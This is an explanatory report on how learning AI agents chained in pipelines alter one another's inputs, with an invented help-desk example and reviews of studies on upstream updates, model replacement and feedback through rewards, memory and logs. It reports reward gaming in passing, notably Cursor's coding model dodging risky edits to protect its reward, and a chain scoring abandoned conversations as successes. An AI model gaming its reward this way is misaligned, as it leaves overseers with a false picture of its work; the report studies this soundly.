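# Co-adaptation loops and runaway drift in chains of learning AI agents

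## Learning agents in a chain

In a chain of AI agents, also called a pipeline, each agent's output is the next one's input. Companies build such chains to answer customers or to research a question on the web. If the agents also learn from experience, each one alters the material the others learn from, and they can keep adjusting to one another after whatever started the adjustment has gone. This feedback is called a co-adaptive loop. Some loops settle, but others could in principle carry a chain further and further from the behaviour its builders tested, which is roughly what people mean by runaway drift. Much of the theory comes from simplified mathematical models, and few experiments have studied chains in which several language-model agents learn at once.

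This report uses an invented example throughout. A company that sells software subscriptions puts three agents between its customers and its help desk. The triage agent reads and summarises each request. The research agent uses the summary to look for the answer in help pages and old tickets, and the reply agent turns the research agent's findings into a message. Work flows downstream from triage to reply, so the triage agent is upstream of the other two.

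Intercom, a customer-service software company, runs a real chain much like this one, called Fin. Its product page, *AI engineered for precision, speed, and reliability*, lists five stages: refining the customer's query, retrieving documents, reranking them, generating an answer and checking it. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) reports that Fin resolves almost two million issues a week and that the company has been replacing the chain's off-the-shelf models with models it trains on its own data.

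The word "agent" has stricter and looser uses. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reserves it for language models that use tools autonomously in a loop, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires planning and little or no human oversight. A Fin stage that only fetches documents meets neither definition. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses the word more loosely, treating a single model call as the limiting case of an agent. The looser use is better here because a stage can take part in a co-adaptation loop without planning, as long as it works on another stage's output and has some way of changing.

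*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". The harness is the code, prompts, tools and memory around a model that determine what reaches the model and how its outputs take effect. The triage agent's harness includes the instruction to summarise, the lookup that fetches the customer's subscription plan and the script that passes the summary on.

An agent's input distribution is the range of inputs it receives and how often each kind occurs. The triage agent's input distribution depends mostly on customers, such as how many report login problems and how many request refunds. The research agent's depends mainly on the triage agent, because it reads the triage agent's summaries and never the customers' own words. If the summaries change, the research agent's input distribution changes too, even if customers send the same messages as before.

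### Where an agent can change

Adaptation is a lasting change in an agent's behaviour made in response to experience. A research agent that finds a help page missing and tries another has not adapted if it starts the next task from the same point as the last. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) requires more of a "self-evolving" agent: some measure of success must guide the change, and the agent must control the process without a human approving each step. Those conditions suit the paper's security analysis but are too narrow for chains, where a memory that stores every ticket indiscriminately, or a model that engineers retrain each quarter, can also alter what the next agent receives.

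Surveys differ slightly in how they divide up the parts of an agent that can change. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025), for instance, lists the model, context, tools and architecture. Splitting context into prompts and memory, and treating the harness's remaining control code separately, gives five parts: the model, prompts, memory, tools and control code.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and training adjusts them. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on narrower material. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method that typically performs as well as fine-tuning all the weights while updating less than 1% of them. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good work. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples. The agent makes attempts, each scored with a number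 called a reward, and each update makes the choices that did better than expected more likely. In a chain, the reward often arrives only at the end, when the customer reacts, and it scores all the agents' work together. The triage agent can therefore be rewarded for a poor summary that the research agent made up for.

How often the weights change varies widely. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its coding model on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Fin's retrieval model had been in service for about a year when *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin* (Patel, 2025) described its replacement, partly because of the cost of recomputing the stored representations of more than 300 million documents at each switch.

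Prompts can change much faster, because nobody has to train anything. *ReCreate* (2026) reviews several methods, including one that rewrites an agent's prompt as it works, based on the record of its own runs. Memory can change after every task. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a critique of its own failure and stores it for next time. Fast changes can also have large effects. Anthropic remarks that early in a system's development, a prompt tweak might raise its success rate from 30% to 80%.

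For tools, the learning signal is usually whether the tool worked. Anthropic built an agent that tried out a flawed tool dozens of times and then rewrote its description. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time, so one agent's learning had changed other agents' working conditions. In *JoMoHa*, Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026) train one model to write the harness's control code for a second model, and they reward both according to whether the second model completes the task.

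Changes outside the weights are easier to undo. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls them fast and reversible, whereas Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can precisely roll back a change to weights. A company can redeploy last month's model, but it cannot remove a single lesson from this month's. Reversibility is less useful in a chain than it seems, because other agents may have adapted to the change. If the company restores the triage agent's old prompt after the research agent has spent a month learning from the new summaries, the research agent will now find the old summaries unfamiliar.

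### One trip round the loop

Suppose the triage agent earns a point for each conversation that ends without a human stepping in and receives a small penalty for every word of summary. (The numbers in this example are invented.) At first, its summaries are about 120 words long and mention the customer's plan, the device and whatever the customer has already tried. Some are shorter by chance. The research agent copes with most of these, and the triage agent receives a smaller penalty, so training makes its summaries shorter. After a few rounds, they are down to 40 words and mostly omit what the customer has already tried.

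The research agent now has a different input distribution. Its own reward depends on finding passages that the reply agent uses. "Cannot log in, annual plan" fits a dozen help pages, so the research agent learns to pass on eight passages instead of three. With no indication of which passage applies, the reply agent learns to write longer messages that go through several possible fixes.

Some customers find their fix in the list in the longer message. Others write back to complain that they tried all of those steps the day before, and a few give up. The company's log doesn't distinguish the conversations they abandon from those that needed no human. These reactions go into the triage agent's next batch of training data. This is an example of a return path, which is any route by which a change downstream alters what an upstream agent learns from.

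The triage agent may next lengthen its summaries or shorten them further. If the complaints lower the score of conversations that began with a short summary, it will put some of the detail back. But the wider search and the catch-all replies may have made short summaries safer than they were, and the customers who gave up count as successes. In that case the agent earns more reward by cutting again, perhaps to 25 words, and the second trip around the loop starts from there. Which outcome occurs depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one trip multiplies a small change. No agent in this example malfunctions, since each improves its own reward given what the others are doing at the time.

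Parts of this arrangement exist in Intercom's Fin. Patel trained the new retrieval model on logs of about two million real customer queries. Documents counted as good examples if the answer-writing stage had used them and a language model in the reranking step had scored them highly, so the retrieval model learned from the choices of later stages. When Intercom tested the new model on live customers, more conversations ended without human help, though the company does not disclose the size of the gain, and the answer-writing stage cited more documents. Intercom also built its test for the reranking model partly from passages that answers had cited in conversations with a confirmed resolution, and it trains the answer-writing model on Fin's production data.

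This is decent evidence that real chains contain return paths, but not that they contain a self-sustaining loop. Patel describes one round of retrieval training, which had good results. For the loop to repeat, the changed citations would have to feed into further training that changed retrieval again.

### Frozen chains, outside change and a single learner

A chain of agents can fail even if none of them learns. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes that a language model's weights do not change during use. If nobody edits the prompts, memory or tools either, the whole chain is frozen, but a bad summary still leads to a bad search and a bad reply. Anthropic reports that errors compound in its research system, where a lead agent assigns work to subagents, and that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably change what the subagents do. Such failures can be serious, but given the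 same mix of requests, a frozen chain will produce about the same mix of failures next month as today, because nothing in it responds to them.

Repairing a frozen chain can still go wrong in a way that resembles co-adaptation. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied a four-step chain for online-shop customer service, made up of a query rewriter, a planner, a router that picks the next tool and a response writer. The router contributed most to the failures, so they tried to fix it by adding five corrected examples to its prompt. Performance got worse with two of the three language models they tried and hardly changed with the third. Applying the same fix to the query rewriter, which sits where the triage agent sits, gave better results than applying it to the router with all three models, though its gain over the unchanged chain was not statistically significant after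 correction for multiple tests.

Their explanation is that later modules fit the characteristic errors of earlier ones, so correcting those errors breaks the fit. This is plausible but weakly supported. They measured "fit" by the share of tasks in which the router did better once its inputs had been cleaned up, but any module that depends on its inputs could show the same improvement. The measure correlated with harm across only three models, and Yoon and Kim themselves describe the evidence as correlational. No module in the experiment learned from its neighbours over time. At most, the experiment shows how a mismatch between stages can do harm, which is relevant to learning chains because any update could create such a mismatch.

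Change can also come from outside the chain, as when the company launches a product and requests turn to a new subject. *MetaGen* (2026) tests this kind of change with a stream of 150 questions that switches from general knowledge to sentence inference and then to programming. The adapting system answered 92.7% correctly and a frozen one 90.0%, a difference of four questions. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) takes tasks that an agent has already solved, finds an assumption about the environment that the solution relied on, and breaks it. In both cases the experimenters fix the change in advance, so it would have come whatever the agents did. A product launch and a newly terse triage agent may look identical to the research agent, since each appears as a shift in its inputs. The way to distinguish them is to check whether the agent's own earlier adaptation helped to cause the shift.

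An agent can also drift by itself. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's coding model earned part of its reward from the edits it made and received no penalty for code it did not write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, and the rate of editing fell until the team noticed and changed the reward. This is a feedback loop, because the model's behaviour shapes the reactions it trains on, but it has only one learning agent and one reward to repair. With two learners, repairing one changes the conditions the other learns under. For example, when Wu and colleagues trained a model and the writer of its harness in alternating phases, success on a set of simulated household tasks rose from 83.0% to 90.5%, then fell to 31.5%. This experiment needs a closer look later because it is among the most direct available, even though most people would consider both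 learners part of a single agent.

### Fields that study the problem

Researchers in multi-agent learning have long dealt with the problem that each learner's environment includes the other learners and so changes as they learn. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a language model kept revising the reward during training and the objective changed faster than the learners could adapt. A recent survey, *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, extends the subject to language-model agents that put adaptive pressure on one another.

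Performative prediction is the study of models that change the data they are trained on. For example, a bank's credit model affects who gets a loan, which affects the repayment records used to train the next version. The field provides much of the mathematics for determining when repeated retraining stabilizes. Machine-learning engineers encountered the same problem when maintaining products, where improving one model disrupted others that used its output. Adaptive control, an older field, studies controllers that retune themselves while a machine is running. Its main problem is preventing the retuning and the machine from driving each other into instability. Its guarantees usually depend on a mathematical description of the machine, and nobody has a description of comparable quality for a language model reading another model's summaries.

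## How one agent's update changes the next agent's inputs

An induced shift is a change that one agent's adaptation causes in another agent's input distribution, as when the triage agent's shorter summaries changed what the research agent received. Let v be the triage agent before the update and v′ the agent after it, and let customer messages x come from a fixed distribution. The research agent's inputs follow the distribution of v(x) before the update and v′(x) after it. The induced shift is the difference between these two distributions.

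The company can measure it by running the same thousand messages through both versions and comparing the summaries. Because the messages are identical, a product launch cannot account for the difference. A common measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two versions' probabilities of producing a summary in any one class. If 80% of the old summaries mentioned what the customer had already tried and only 10% of the new ones do (invented figures), the distance is at least 0.7. The company cannot tell from the distance whether the research agent will do worse. If the new version added a greeting to every summary, the distance would be close to 1, but the research agent would probably ignore the greeting.

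There is a theoretical limit on how large a shift a small update can cause. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, studied teams of language-model agents that take turns adding messages to a shared conversation. They measure the size of an update by its Kullback-Leibler divergence, δ, which is near zero when the updated agent would write the old agent's messages about as often as the old agent did. They prove that the frequency with which the team meets any given kind of conversation changes by at most

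√2 · γ / (1 − γ) · √δ

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later turns count. Dividing δ by four halves the limit. The limit is loose, however. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01 it allows a change of 1.27, and no frequency can change by more than 1. Nor does it rule out a large update that hardly shifts anything.

### Entanglement and correction cascades

Engineers worried about such shifts long before they chained language models together. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience at Google to explain why systems with learned components cost so much to maintain. "Technical debt" is Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor for the later costs of building software quickly. Engineers limit these costs in ordinary software by separating its parts, so that they can change one without touching the rest. Sculley's group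 argued that learned models erode this separation through entanglement, which they summarized as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the distribution of one input changes, a model may change how it uses all its other inputs.

One of their examples is an input signal that has always been miscalibrated. The model that reads it has probably fitted itself to the error, so silently correcting the signal can harm that model. In the help-desk chain, the triage agent might mark twice as many requests urgent as it should, and the research agent might learn to discount the mark. If an engineer then fixes the triage agent, the research agent will keep discounting marks that are now accurate, and urgent requests will get slower answers.

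A correction cascade builds this problem into the design. When a team has a model for one task and needs one for a slightly different task, it trains a small model to correct the first model's output. Another team may later add a correction to the correction. Each layer depends on the particular errors of the layer below. Sculley and colleagues warn that this can lead to an "improvement deadlock", where making any single component more accurate makes the whole system worse. Yoon and Kim's failed attempt to repair a router looks like a small example of this.

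The paper reports no experiments and relies on the experience of people who ran large systems. As a remedy, it suggests keeping a frozen copy of the upstream signal and switching to the new version only after vetting it. But the copy goes stale, and somebody has to maintain several versions at once. The remedy also requires knowing which systems read the signal, and the paper notes that models often acquire "undeclared consumers", other systems that use a model's output without its maintainers knowing.

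### Better upstream, worse downstream

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) shows that an upstream improvement can do harm even after the downstream agent is retrained. Retraining the research agent may therefore not be enough to fix the problem of the miscalibrated signal, even if a few weeks of accurate urgency marks teach it to trust them.

Wu's group represents a system as a directed graph. Each point is a model, and an arrow from v to w means that w takes v's output as an input. The graph has no cycles, so nothing flows back upstream, and the models train separately. Each model also has its own fixed test. Suppose engineers replace v with v′, which does at least as well on v's test, and then retrain every model downstream. If some downstream model now does worse on its own test, the change is a "self-defeating improvement". Wu's group acknowledges that in practice a better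 upstream model often helps the models below it, and claims only that this isn't guaranteed.

To see where the harm can come from, take one upstream model v and one downstream model w. Write L(w, v) for the downstream error when w reads v's output, and L\* for the lowest error any system could achieve on the task. Two other downstream models matter. One, w†, is the best conceivable reader of v's output. The other, w_H, is the best reader among the kinds of model the engineers are able to train. The excess error then splits into three parts:

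L(w, v) − L\* = [L(w†, v) − L\*] + [L(w_H, v) − L(w†, v)] + [L(w, v) − L(w_H, v)]

The middle quantities cancel, so the equation always holds. If retraining makes the downstream model perform worse, at least one of the brackets must have grown.

The first bracket is the upstream error, the part that even a perfect downstream model could not avoid. It can grow when the two models' tests reward different things. For instance, a later version of an upstream image model might separate cats from dogs more cleanly by making all dogs look alike, which would remove the information a downstream model needs to tell dog breeds apart. Similarly, if the 40-word summary omits what the customer has tried, and the research agent has no other source for it, the agent cannot learn to recover it.

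The second bracket is the downstream approximation error. Wu's group illustrates it with an upstream model that maps each example to a point on a plane and a downstream model that separates two classes with a straight line. The improved upstream model puts the points closer to their true positions, but the true positions need a curved boundary, so a straight line separates them less well than it separated the old, less accurate points.

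The downstream estimation error, the last bracket, comes from limited data and imperfect training. In the paper's illustration, the downstream model can draw curved boundaries, including a good one, but it has only six labelled examples. After the upstream improvement, the best boundary is more complicated, and six examples are too few to find it.

When a downstream model takes input from two upstream models, it can also suffer from what the paper calls upstream compatibility error. For example, the two upstream models may make opposite mistakes that the downstream model has learned to combine into perfect answers. If engineers then correct one upstream model, the downstream model loses the pattern it used to identify the other's mistakes. Or the improved model may end up giving the same outputs as the other, so that the downstream model in effect receives the same information twice. The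 help-desk chain could have this problem if the reply agent read both the triage summary and the research agent's findings.

### Cars and pedestrians

These illustrations are deliberately simple. Wu and colleagues looked for the effect in a realistic system that they built, of the kind a self-driving car might use. Two cameras side by side take a pair of pictures. An upstream model estimates the disparity of each pixel, which is how far the same spot moves between the two pictures. Nearby objects have larger disparities than distant ones. A fixed formula turns the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and separate downstream models look for cars and pedestrians in it.

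The researchers trained one version of the upstream model to minimise depth error and another to minimise disparity error. The upstream test also measured disparity error, and the second version averaged 1.21, compared with 1.28 for the first. The researchers tried two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, and scored them by average precision, where higher is better.

| Detector, scored on three-dimensional boxes | With the original upstream model | With the "improved" one |
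|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

Three of the four scores fell. The fourth barely changed, but that detector's bird's-eye-view score fell from 50.49 to 48.29. The paper gives single figures without error bars, so the losses of about one point for cars may be partly luck. The Point-RCNN pedestrian detector's loss of nearly seven points is harder to explain that way.

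The researchers attribute the two losses to different parts of the error. They attribute the car detector's loss to upstream error, because training on disparity made the upstream model more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond, where most cars are. For cars, it seems that the second model was never really better and the engineers chose the wrong test. A test based on depth might have caught the problem. But an upstream team often can't choose a test that suits everyone who uses its output, particularly if some of those users are undeclared.

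The objection does not work for pedestrians. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, the range where the new upstream model was more accurate. But the detectors had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and the noisier data on distant ones seems to have made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new upstream model gave better results than the old one, by 34.20 to 30.53 with Point-RCNN and by 46.14 to 44.10 with Frustum PointNet. This supports the researchers' diagnosis that the new model's output contained useful information that the detectors had not learned to use in the first round of retraining. Even so, Point-RCNN's 34.20 is slightly below the 34.42 it scored before any of these changes.

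### The limits of retraining

Ordinary retraining can reduce only part of the error in the formula. It changes w, but the upstream error does not contain w, so no downstream learning can reduce it. The approximation error shrinks only if the engineers allow a wider range of downstream models. Within a fixed range, retraining can reduce only the estimation error, and only with enough data of the right kind.

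Wu's group worked with image models, but the formula does not depend on what the models process, so we can also use it to predict where language-model agents might get stuck. A research agent that can adapt only by rewriting its prompt has a narrower range of behaviour than one that can also change its tools and weights. If it learns from a few hundred rated tickets, it may not find the best response to the new summaries even when that response is within its range. The image experiment does not test these predictions.

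An alternative is to train both models together, using the downstream error to correct the upstream model directly. *Fixes That Fail* lists reasons this is often impractical: an outside supplier may own one of the models, the models may retrain on very different schedules, and an upstream model may have thousands of downstream users whose needs conflict.

In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) examined the case where components have different owners. They say a developer faces "dispersed control" when someone upstream can make a change that the developer cannot reverse by adjusting their own component. They then looked at how an upstream design choice limits a developer who fine-tunes someone else's model, using fairness requirements as the example.

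Their theorem covers a simple case. The upstream model computes a set of features for each input and adds them up using a list of weights. The downstream developer keeps the features and learns a new list of weights, r. The upstream developer has trained the model so that its output hardly depends on one attribute, such as an applicant's sex. The downstream developer wants its output hardly to depend on a second attribute, such as age. The theorem states that

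(ε_v / ε_p) · C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ η_v · C₆

Here ε_p is how much the upstream model still depends on the first attribute, and ε_v is how much the fine-tuned model does. The downstream developer tolerates a dependence of η_v on the second attribute, and ‖r‖ is the overall size of the new weights. C₅ and C₆ depend on the features, the two sets of weights and the kinds of requirement involved. On the left, undoing the upstream restriction makes ε_v large compared with ε_p, which forces the new weights to be large. On the right, a strict requirement of the developer's own keeps them small. A downstream developer can therefore reverse the upstream choice, but only by loosening its own requirement or losing accuracy.

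To test this, the researchers trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell water birds from land birds. Water birds mostly appeared against water, and fairness meant that the background should not affect the answer. The researchers trained base models under fairness penalties of different kinds and strengths, then fine-tuned each one under another range of penalties. The stronger the base model's penalty, the worse the combinations of accuracy and fairness that its fine-tuned versions could reach. The kind of penalty used on the base model also affected those combinations more than the kind used in fine-tuning.

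Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned only the final layer of each model, and retraining every layer might avoid much of the limit. But the restricted version is arguably the better comparison for a chain of agents, because the research agent can learn to use the triage agent's summary differently but cannot change how the triage agent reads a customer's message.

### Replacing an upstream language model

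Companies that build on other firms' language models cannot always decide when those models change. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a product that helps contact-centre staff with an average of 5.3 million chats a month. Its developers have had to move to a new model roughly every 12 months because suppliers retire the old ones. Although such a replacement is not adaptation, because it does not respond to the chain's own experience, it still changes the next agent's inputs. Studies of replacement can therefore indicate how big such shifts get and what damage they do, though replacing a model may change it far more than a single training step would.

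An update to one agent can greatly change the next agent's inputs. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) had several versions of the same companies' models review scientific papers. Under one prompt, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 accepted 95% of them and Opus 5.5 accepted 21%. When both were told that about 30% of submissions are accepted, the older model accepted 92% and the newer one 12%. The samples were small, with 24 ratings per model in at least one of the comparisons, but the gap was at least 43 percentage points under every change of instructions and software tested. The test does not establish which version judges better, but an agent that processes accepted papers would lose most of its input if the reviewing agent switched from the older model to the newer one.

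*When the Model Retires* (2026) examined what happened to open-source applications when suppliers withdrew the models they used. In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the application failed silently because its error-handling code turned the failed call into an apology, an empty result or some other substitute. One application identified every dog as a golden retriever. In a chain of learning agents, the next agent could learn from such answers as if they were real data.

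To determine how an upstream change affects a downstream agent, researchers need to measure the downstream agent's performance before the change, just after it, and again once the agent has had time to adapt. If the first two measurements match, the change had no effect. If performance drops and then returns to at least its old level, adaptation has repaired the loss. If it stays below the old level, some of the loss remains. Few studies take all three measurements. The tables in *Fixes That Fail*, for example, omit the old detectors' performance with the new upstream model before retraining.

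In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), swapping the model made little difference to how often agents followed their instructions under pressure. The compliance rates for the three models were 93.8%, 94.5% and 97.1%. But averages can hide changes, and *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) found both reliable improvements and reliable losses in all nine of its combinations of model migration and benchmark. On a test of following instructions, the latest migration lowered scores by 3.9 points under strict scoring and 0.04 points under loose scoring. A downstream script that needs an exact format resembles the strict scorer, while a language model reading the same text may be closer to the loose one. The same upstream update could therefore break the script without affecting the language model.

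The same problem affects prompts that engineers tune to one model and then use with another. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tried 49 such transfers on chess puzzles. The borrowed prompt helped in 31, hurt in 16 and made no difference on average in 2. The prompt that had helped its own model most made five of the others worse. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), testing 11 models on a language-inference task, found transfers mostly neutral or harmful, with an average loss of 1.4%. It is hard to predict from these results whether a given prompt will still work with a new model, which seems to depend on the task as well as the pair of models. *MuninAI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which putting a frontier model into existing research agents modestly helped a general-purpose one but made several specialised ones worse. That fits the idea of entanglement,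 since specialised agents presumably have more components built around a particular model's behaviour.

*Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how engineers at the software company Tursio adapt to a new model by running a set of tests, rewriting the prompts that fail, and repeating until everything passes. The first migration took a couple of months, and a more structured procedure cut that to a couple of weeks. People can therefore repair the losses caused by a model change, at least those the tests detect. An agent adapting by itself might not manage it, and two weeks is a long time if the upstream agent updates every few hours.

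When an agent's performance drops, sometimes the easiest fix is to change its inputs. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a library of written skills for operating apps. On the harder set of 417 tasks, its success rate fell from 52.5% to 49.9%, or about 11 tasks. After the researchers curated the library, the same model's success rate rose to roughly 66%. The library's contents had caused the harm, so retraining the model would have been an indirect fix.

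The most detailed evidence from language-model agents comes from *New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), in which one model began a series of shopping, travel-planning or web-search tasks and a second model finished the series after receiving the first one's full record. The second model tended to pick up the first one's ways of working. A weak model that normally typed short product searches wrote more detailed ones after reading a stronger model's record, and bought the right item. After reading a weak model's record, a strong model mentioned budgets less often and checked its work less often, almost as rarely as the weak model did.

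Part of the strong models' loss came from inheriting the weak model's mistakes, such as wrong purchases. To separate this from the effect on behaviour, the researchers compared only runs in which both models had succeeded and failed on the same earlier tasks. The loss was smaller in these runs but did not disappear. They then tried to reduce it by replacing the weak model's record with summaries. This raised one strong model's average score from 23.7 to 29.9 and another's from 38.6 to 43.8, but both still did worse than when they had handled every task themselves. When the record came from a stronger model, replacing it with summaries roughly halved one weak model's score, from 28.6 to 14.7, because the record had been useful.

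This falls just short of demonstrating a lasting loss. Choi and colleagues edited the record once, at the handover, and did not let the second model learn from its new situation. With enough experience, it might have recovered fully. Xie and colleagues do allow such learning. When they replace one agent in a team, they first train the new agent to behave much like the old one, then resume training the whole team. Their theory puts a lower limit on how the team's performance changes with each later update, but it does not guarantee that the replacement itself will do no harm. The car and pedestrian detectors are still the clearest evidence of a loss that persists after the downstream models have retrained.

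## How changes downstream travel back upstream

A change in the triage agent can pass down the chain as far as the reply agent, but the effects stop there unless the reply agent's actions can affect what the triage agent learns from. Even without that return path, the change can leave the chain worse off, as happened with the pedestrian detectors.

A return path can run outside the chain. In the help-desk example it runs through the customers, so a chain can contain a loop even if every arrow on its engineers' diagram points downstream.

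### One-way and cyclic dependence

In *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) studied when several agents can safely learn at once by dividing single tasks among agents with different rewards. In one example, a robot catches falling fruit in a basket. A body agent moves the robot left or right, and an arm agent moves the basket relative to the body.

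In the one-way version, the body agent sees only the fruit and its own position, and it earns a point for getting directly under the fruit. The arm agent also sees the basket and earns a point when the robot catches the fruit. The arm agent depends on the body agent because the body's movements carry the basket along, but the body agent doesn't depend on the arm agent, so it can learn as if it were alone. Once its behaviour settles, the arm agent has a fixed problem to solve and can settle too. The same reasoning applies to any number of agents, as long as no chain of dependence loops back to an earlier agent.

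The cyclic version uses the same robot, but both agents see everything and the rewards are different. The body agent now earns its point for a catch, and the arm agent earns one for getting the basket under the fruit. Because each agent depends on the other, the environment of one changes whenever the other learns. Van Seijen's group therefore does not guarantee that agents learning in parallel will reach a stable result.

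A system is "stable" here only if the agents' combined behaviour reaches a fixed point that is the same whichever learning method they use. Agents that always settle, but in different places under different methods, are not stable in this sense. So the lack of a guarantee for cyclic systems does not mean that they will go wrong. The guarantee for one-way systems holds only if the rest of the world does not change. If customers' requests keep changing, the triage agent may never settle, and the agents below it may keep adjusting even though there is no loop.

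The choice of reward could make the same difference in the help-desk chain. If the triage agent were rewarded for passing a fixed check that each summary mentions the customer's plan and previous attempts, its reward would not depend on the later agents. Rewarding it for resolved conversations makes the dependence cyclic, because the later agents use its summaries and its reward depends on their results.

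Return paths can also be useful. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) borrows the terms "open-loop" (without feedback) and "closed-loop" (with feedback) from dynamical systems theory, and notes that closing the loop can give a system desirable properties. For instance, customers' complaints might lead the triage agent to put missing details back.

### Rewards and critiques

A reward shared by the whole chain carries very little information, because it does not show which agent was responsible for the result. It arrives only once the outcome is known, which may take seconds if a program can check the result, or days if the company has to wait for a customer to write back. The agent then learns from the reward only at its next update.

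The designers built this return path, so they know about it, but they may misjudge its effects. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* describes two methods, MARFT and Stronger-MAS, for estimating how much of a shared reward each agent deserves. Accurate credit would stop the triage agent from being rewarded when the research agent makes up for a poor summary. But the return path would remain, because the value of a short summary depends on how the research agent currently reads summaries. The correct credit therefore changes whenever the research agent learns.

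A later agent can also rate or criticise an earlier agent's work. Criticism can give more information than a score. For example, the research agent could tell the triage agent exactly which detail was missing, perhaps before the task ends. WaltzRL, another of the survey's examples, trains a conversation agent together with a critique agent. The critique agent earns a reward only when its suggestions improve the conversation agent's next response, so each learns from the other's behaviour.

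Designers also include critiques deliberately, but they may not notice if the critic's standards change. How those standards change depends largely on what the critic learns from. RL Tango trains its verifier, the agent that checks the work, on whether the final answers were correct. CoVerRL is for cases where no correct answers are supplied, so it trains its verifier on the answers most attempts agree on. If most attempts make the same mistake, the verifier could learn to approve it and teach it to the agent whose work it checks.

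### Shared memory and reused logs

Agents can also affect one another through anything they all read and write. *Artificial Id* (2026), which discusses how persistent agents adapt to consequences, lists shared files, code, databases and queues as examples. In CORAL, a system covered in the co-evolution survey, agents work separately but share their attempts, notes and skills through a common memory.

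Suppose the reply agent saves a note that customers with login problems like to see every possible fix. If the triage agent reads the note before writing its next summary, it may conclude that the fixes the customer has already tried no longer matter. It can read the note within seconds of its being saved, but it sees only the reply agent's conclusion, without the evidence. The designers know the memory exists, but they may not know which agents have relied on a given note.

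*Memory Contagion* (2026) tested whether a biased evaluator's preferences can reach later agents through a shared memory. A bias towards length did spread, at least with older models, and was still detectable when only 20% of the memories were biased. A bias towards authority did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. For a loop to form, the later agents would also have to influence what goes into the memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites research in which malicious content spread more readily among agents with a shared memory than among agents with separate ones, but deliberate attacks may spread differently from ordinary lessons.

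When a company reuses logs as training data, its models train on whole outputs, including features that nobody meant to teach. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI traced this to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to favour answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

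The habit also spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI's explanation includes a feedback loop in which the model's outputs mentioned goblins, the company used model outputs for fine-tuning, and the model became more likely to mention goblins again. OpenAI first measured the increase in November, but connected it to the personality only months later, after noticing a bigger rise with GPT-5.4. By the time it retired the personality in March, GPT-5.5 was already in training.

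OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, but it reports no test that separates the effect of reusing outputs from the tendency of a rewarded style to spread within a model. The case also involves successive versions of one model, so it is not direct evidence about two agents. In a chain, the triage agent might pick up one of the reply agent's habits by training on the same conversation logs.

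### Customers and engineers

Customers may learn that the help desk handles short messages badly, or discover which words get them through to a human. Their reactions change the triage agent's inputs as well as its scores. These changes may take weeks or months, since most people rarely contact a help desk. The designers may see the new messages without realising that their own chain caused them.

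*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes how people react to a model in ways that make its predictions more favourable to them. It also describes a "sampling feedback loop", in which a group supplies less of the training data each round and may eventually disappear from the data. For example, if customers with difficult problems stop using the help desk, the log will contain fewer difficult problems, and the next triage agent will learn less about them.

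A learning system can settle into a steady state even when the public reacts to it. In *Strategic Distribution Shift of Interacting Agents via Coupled Gradient Flows*, Conger, Hoffmann and colleagues used linked equations to model a learning algorithm and the population that responds to it. They proved that repeated retraining approaches a steady state both when the two sides cooperate with unequal information and when users act strategically against the algorithm. The proof covers a simplified model, not a chain of language-model agents. A steady state can also be a bad one; the same model reproduces polarisation, for instance.

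Markets can also carry changes back upstream, through prices and purchases. The delay may be very short, and a company may have no record of the other systems that are reacting.

Engineers can also form a return path. Suppose customers complain that the replies are too long, and an engineer responds by editing the triage agent's prompt. The edit carries the engineer's diagnosis upstream. That diagnosis may be much more informative than a score, but it may also be wrong, as Yoon and Kim's was when they tried to repair a router. The delay could range from an afternoon to several months.

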